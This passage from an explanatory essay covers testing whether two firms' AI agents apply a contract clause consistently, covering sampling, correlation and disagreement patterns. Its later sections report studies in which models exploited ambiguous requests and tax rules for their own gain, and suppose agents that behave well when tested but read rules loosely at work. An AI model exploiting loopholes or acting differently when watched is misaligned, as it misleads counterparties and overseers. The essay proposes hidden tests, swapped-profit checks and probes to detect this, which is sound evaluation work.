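The firms would need 498 random cases, but only nine borderline ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. They can still estimate the overall rate from the second sample by weighting each type of case by how common it is in practice. With no disagreements on ordinary cases and 45 on borderline ones, the estimate is again 0.6%.

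For a rare term, most verdicts will be "doesn't apply" even within one type of case. The firms should therefore also take the fields that at least one agent counts as quasi-identifiers and check how many of them both agents count.

The bound of 1% also assumes that the cases are independent. If the firms write 30 scenarios and make ten versions of each by changing names and amounts, the agents will probably agree or disagree on most versions of a scenario together. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the 300 cases carry as much information as

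$$\frac{300}{1+(10-1)\times0.5}\approx55$$

independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 5%.

The direction of the disagreements also helps explain their cause. If agent A applies "serious harm" in 40 of the 45 disputed cases and agent B in five, A probably has a lower cut-off, and writing an amount into the clause might settle most of the disputes. If the split is 23 to 22, the agents are weighing different things, and no single amount will reconcile them. The firms could then rewrite the clause around the disputed cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach to rules for AI systems, giving a model the examples on which judges disagreed most and having it refine the rule. The firms would need fresh cases to check the new wording, and would have to test again whenever either firm changed its model.

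### When an agent gains from the gap

The disagreements so far have been accidental, but an agent with something to gain can look for cases where the clause is unclear. If agent B sells tables to researchers and can choose which fields to include, it might raise the borderline share of its disclosures from 2% to 20%. The agents would then disagree on 6% of B's disclosures instead of 0.6%, even though neither had changed how it reads the clause. B would also pick whichever reading suits it, so the disagreements would favor B instead of going both ways as accidental ones do.

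Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether models exploit ambiguity in requests. They told a model to comply with requests but keep as many of its gold rings (or other objects) as possible. A user then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. When asked separately, it always answered that the user wanted more than one, so it had understood the request and chosen another reading. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, but the Qwen models and reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 generally gave more than one object. The researchers had given the models the conflicting goal, and all the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results show that models can exploit gaps but don't measure how often today's agents would.

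A second experiment by Choi and colleagues could extend the term test. They gave models tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)", and told them to minimise the tax. They then swapped the tax rates so that the other reading gave the lower tax. A model that always reads the rule the same way gains from only one version, so a model that gains from both is changing its reading to suit its interests, as Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did.

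The firms could likewise present each borderline disclosure twice, once where it would earn agent B's firm money and once where it would cost the firm money. Whether a postcode is a quasi-identifier doesn't depend on who profits, so B's verdict should stay the same. Verdicts can also vary from one run to the next, so the firms should compare the number that change between the two versions with the number that change when they repeat the same question.

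People exploit unclear terms too, and traders can be quick to bet on them. *It's Not on the House*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, reports that about $57 million in trading depended on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show without a microphone. Steptoe reports that two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, settled the question differently. The two agents would be in roughly the same position as these markets, because they would have to apply the same everyday word to the same case.

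An agent might also recognise the test and answer carefully, then read the clause loosely at work. The firms could reduce this risk by hiding test cases in the agents' ordinary work and checking whether the verdicts in each agent's log match those it gave in the test.

### What access to the models' internals would add

Two agents can give the same verdicts for different reasons, so matching verdicts don't show that they would agree on the next case. Agent A might treat a field as a quasi-identifier because few people share its value, and agent B because the field appears on a list it has seen. They would give the same verdicts until they met an identifying field that wasn't on the list. Collecting more verdicts may not reveal the difference. Similarly, in Avitan and Golan's test, millions of judgments didn't reliably identify the model that produced them.

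If the firms had access to both models, they could look for such cases before they arise. They could run many thousands of unlabelled disclosures through both models and pick out those whose nearest neighbours differ most. These would be good candidates for the borderline sample, and nobody would have to judge the rest. This method uses similarity to find individual cases to test, rather than to produce a single score. It would miss cases that both models represent alike but judge differently, so the firms would still need borderline cases from other sources.

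Access to an agent's internal representations would also help distinguish a misunderstanding from a self-serving interpretation. Suppose agent B says that a table contains no quasi-identifiers, but a linear probe finds that B's model represents the table much as it represents tables that do contain them. B may know more than its verdict suggests. This wouldn't prove bad faith, since B may not have used that information. The suspicion of bad faith would be stronger if B's verdict changed when the other firm stood to profit instead, while the probe's result stayed the same.

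Firms that rent their models from a developer usually can't see the parameters, and firm B may not want firm A to inspect its agent anyway. The firms might instead read the agents' written reasoning. Choi and colleagues found that models exploiting a loophole often wrote openly about the ambiguity and their conflicting goals. But an agent might be less open if it knew the other firm would read its reasoning. The test with swapped profits doesn't depend on the agent being open about its reasoning.
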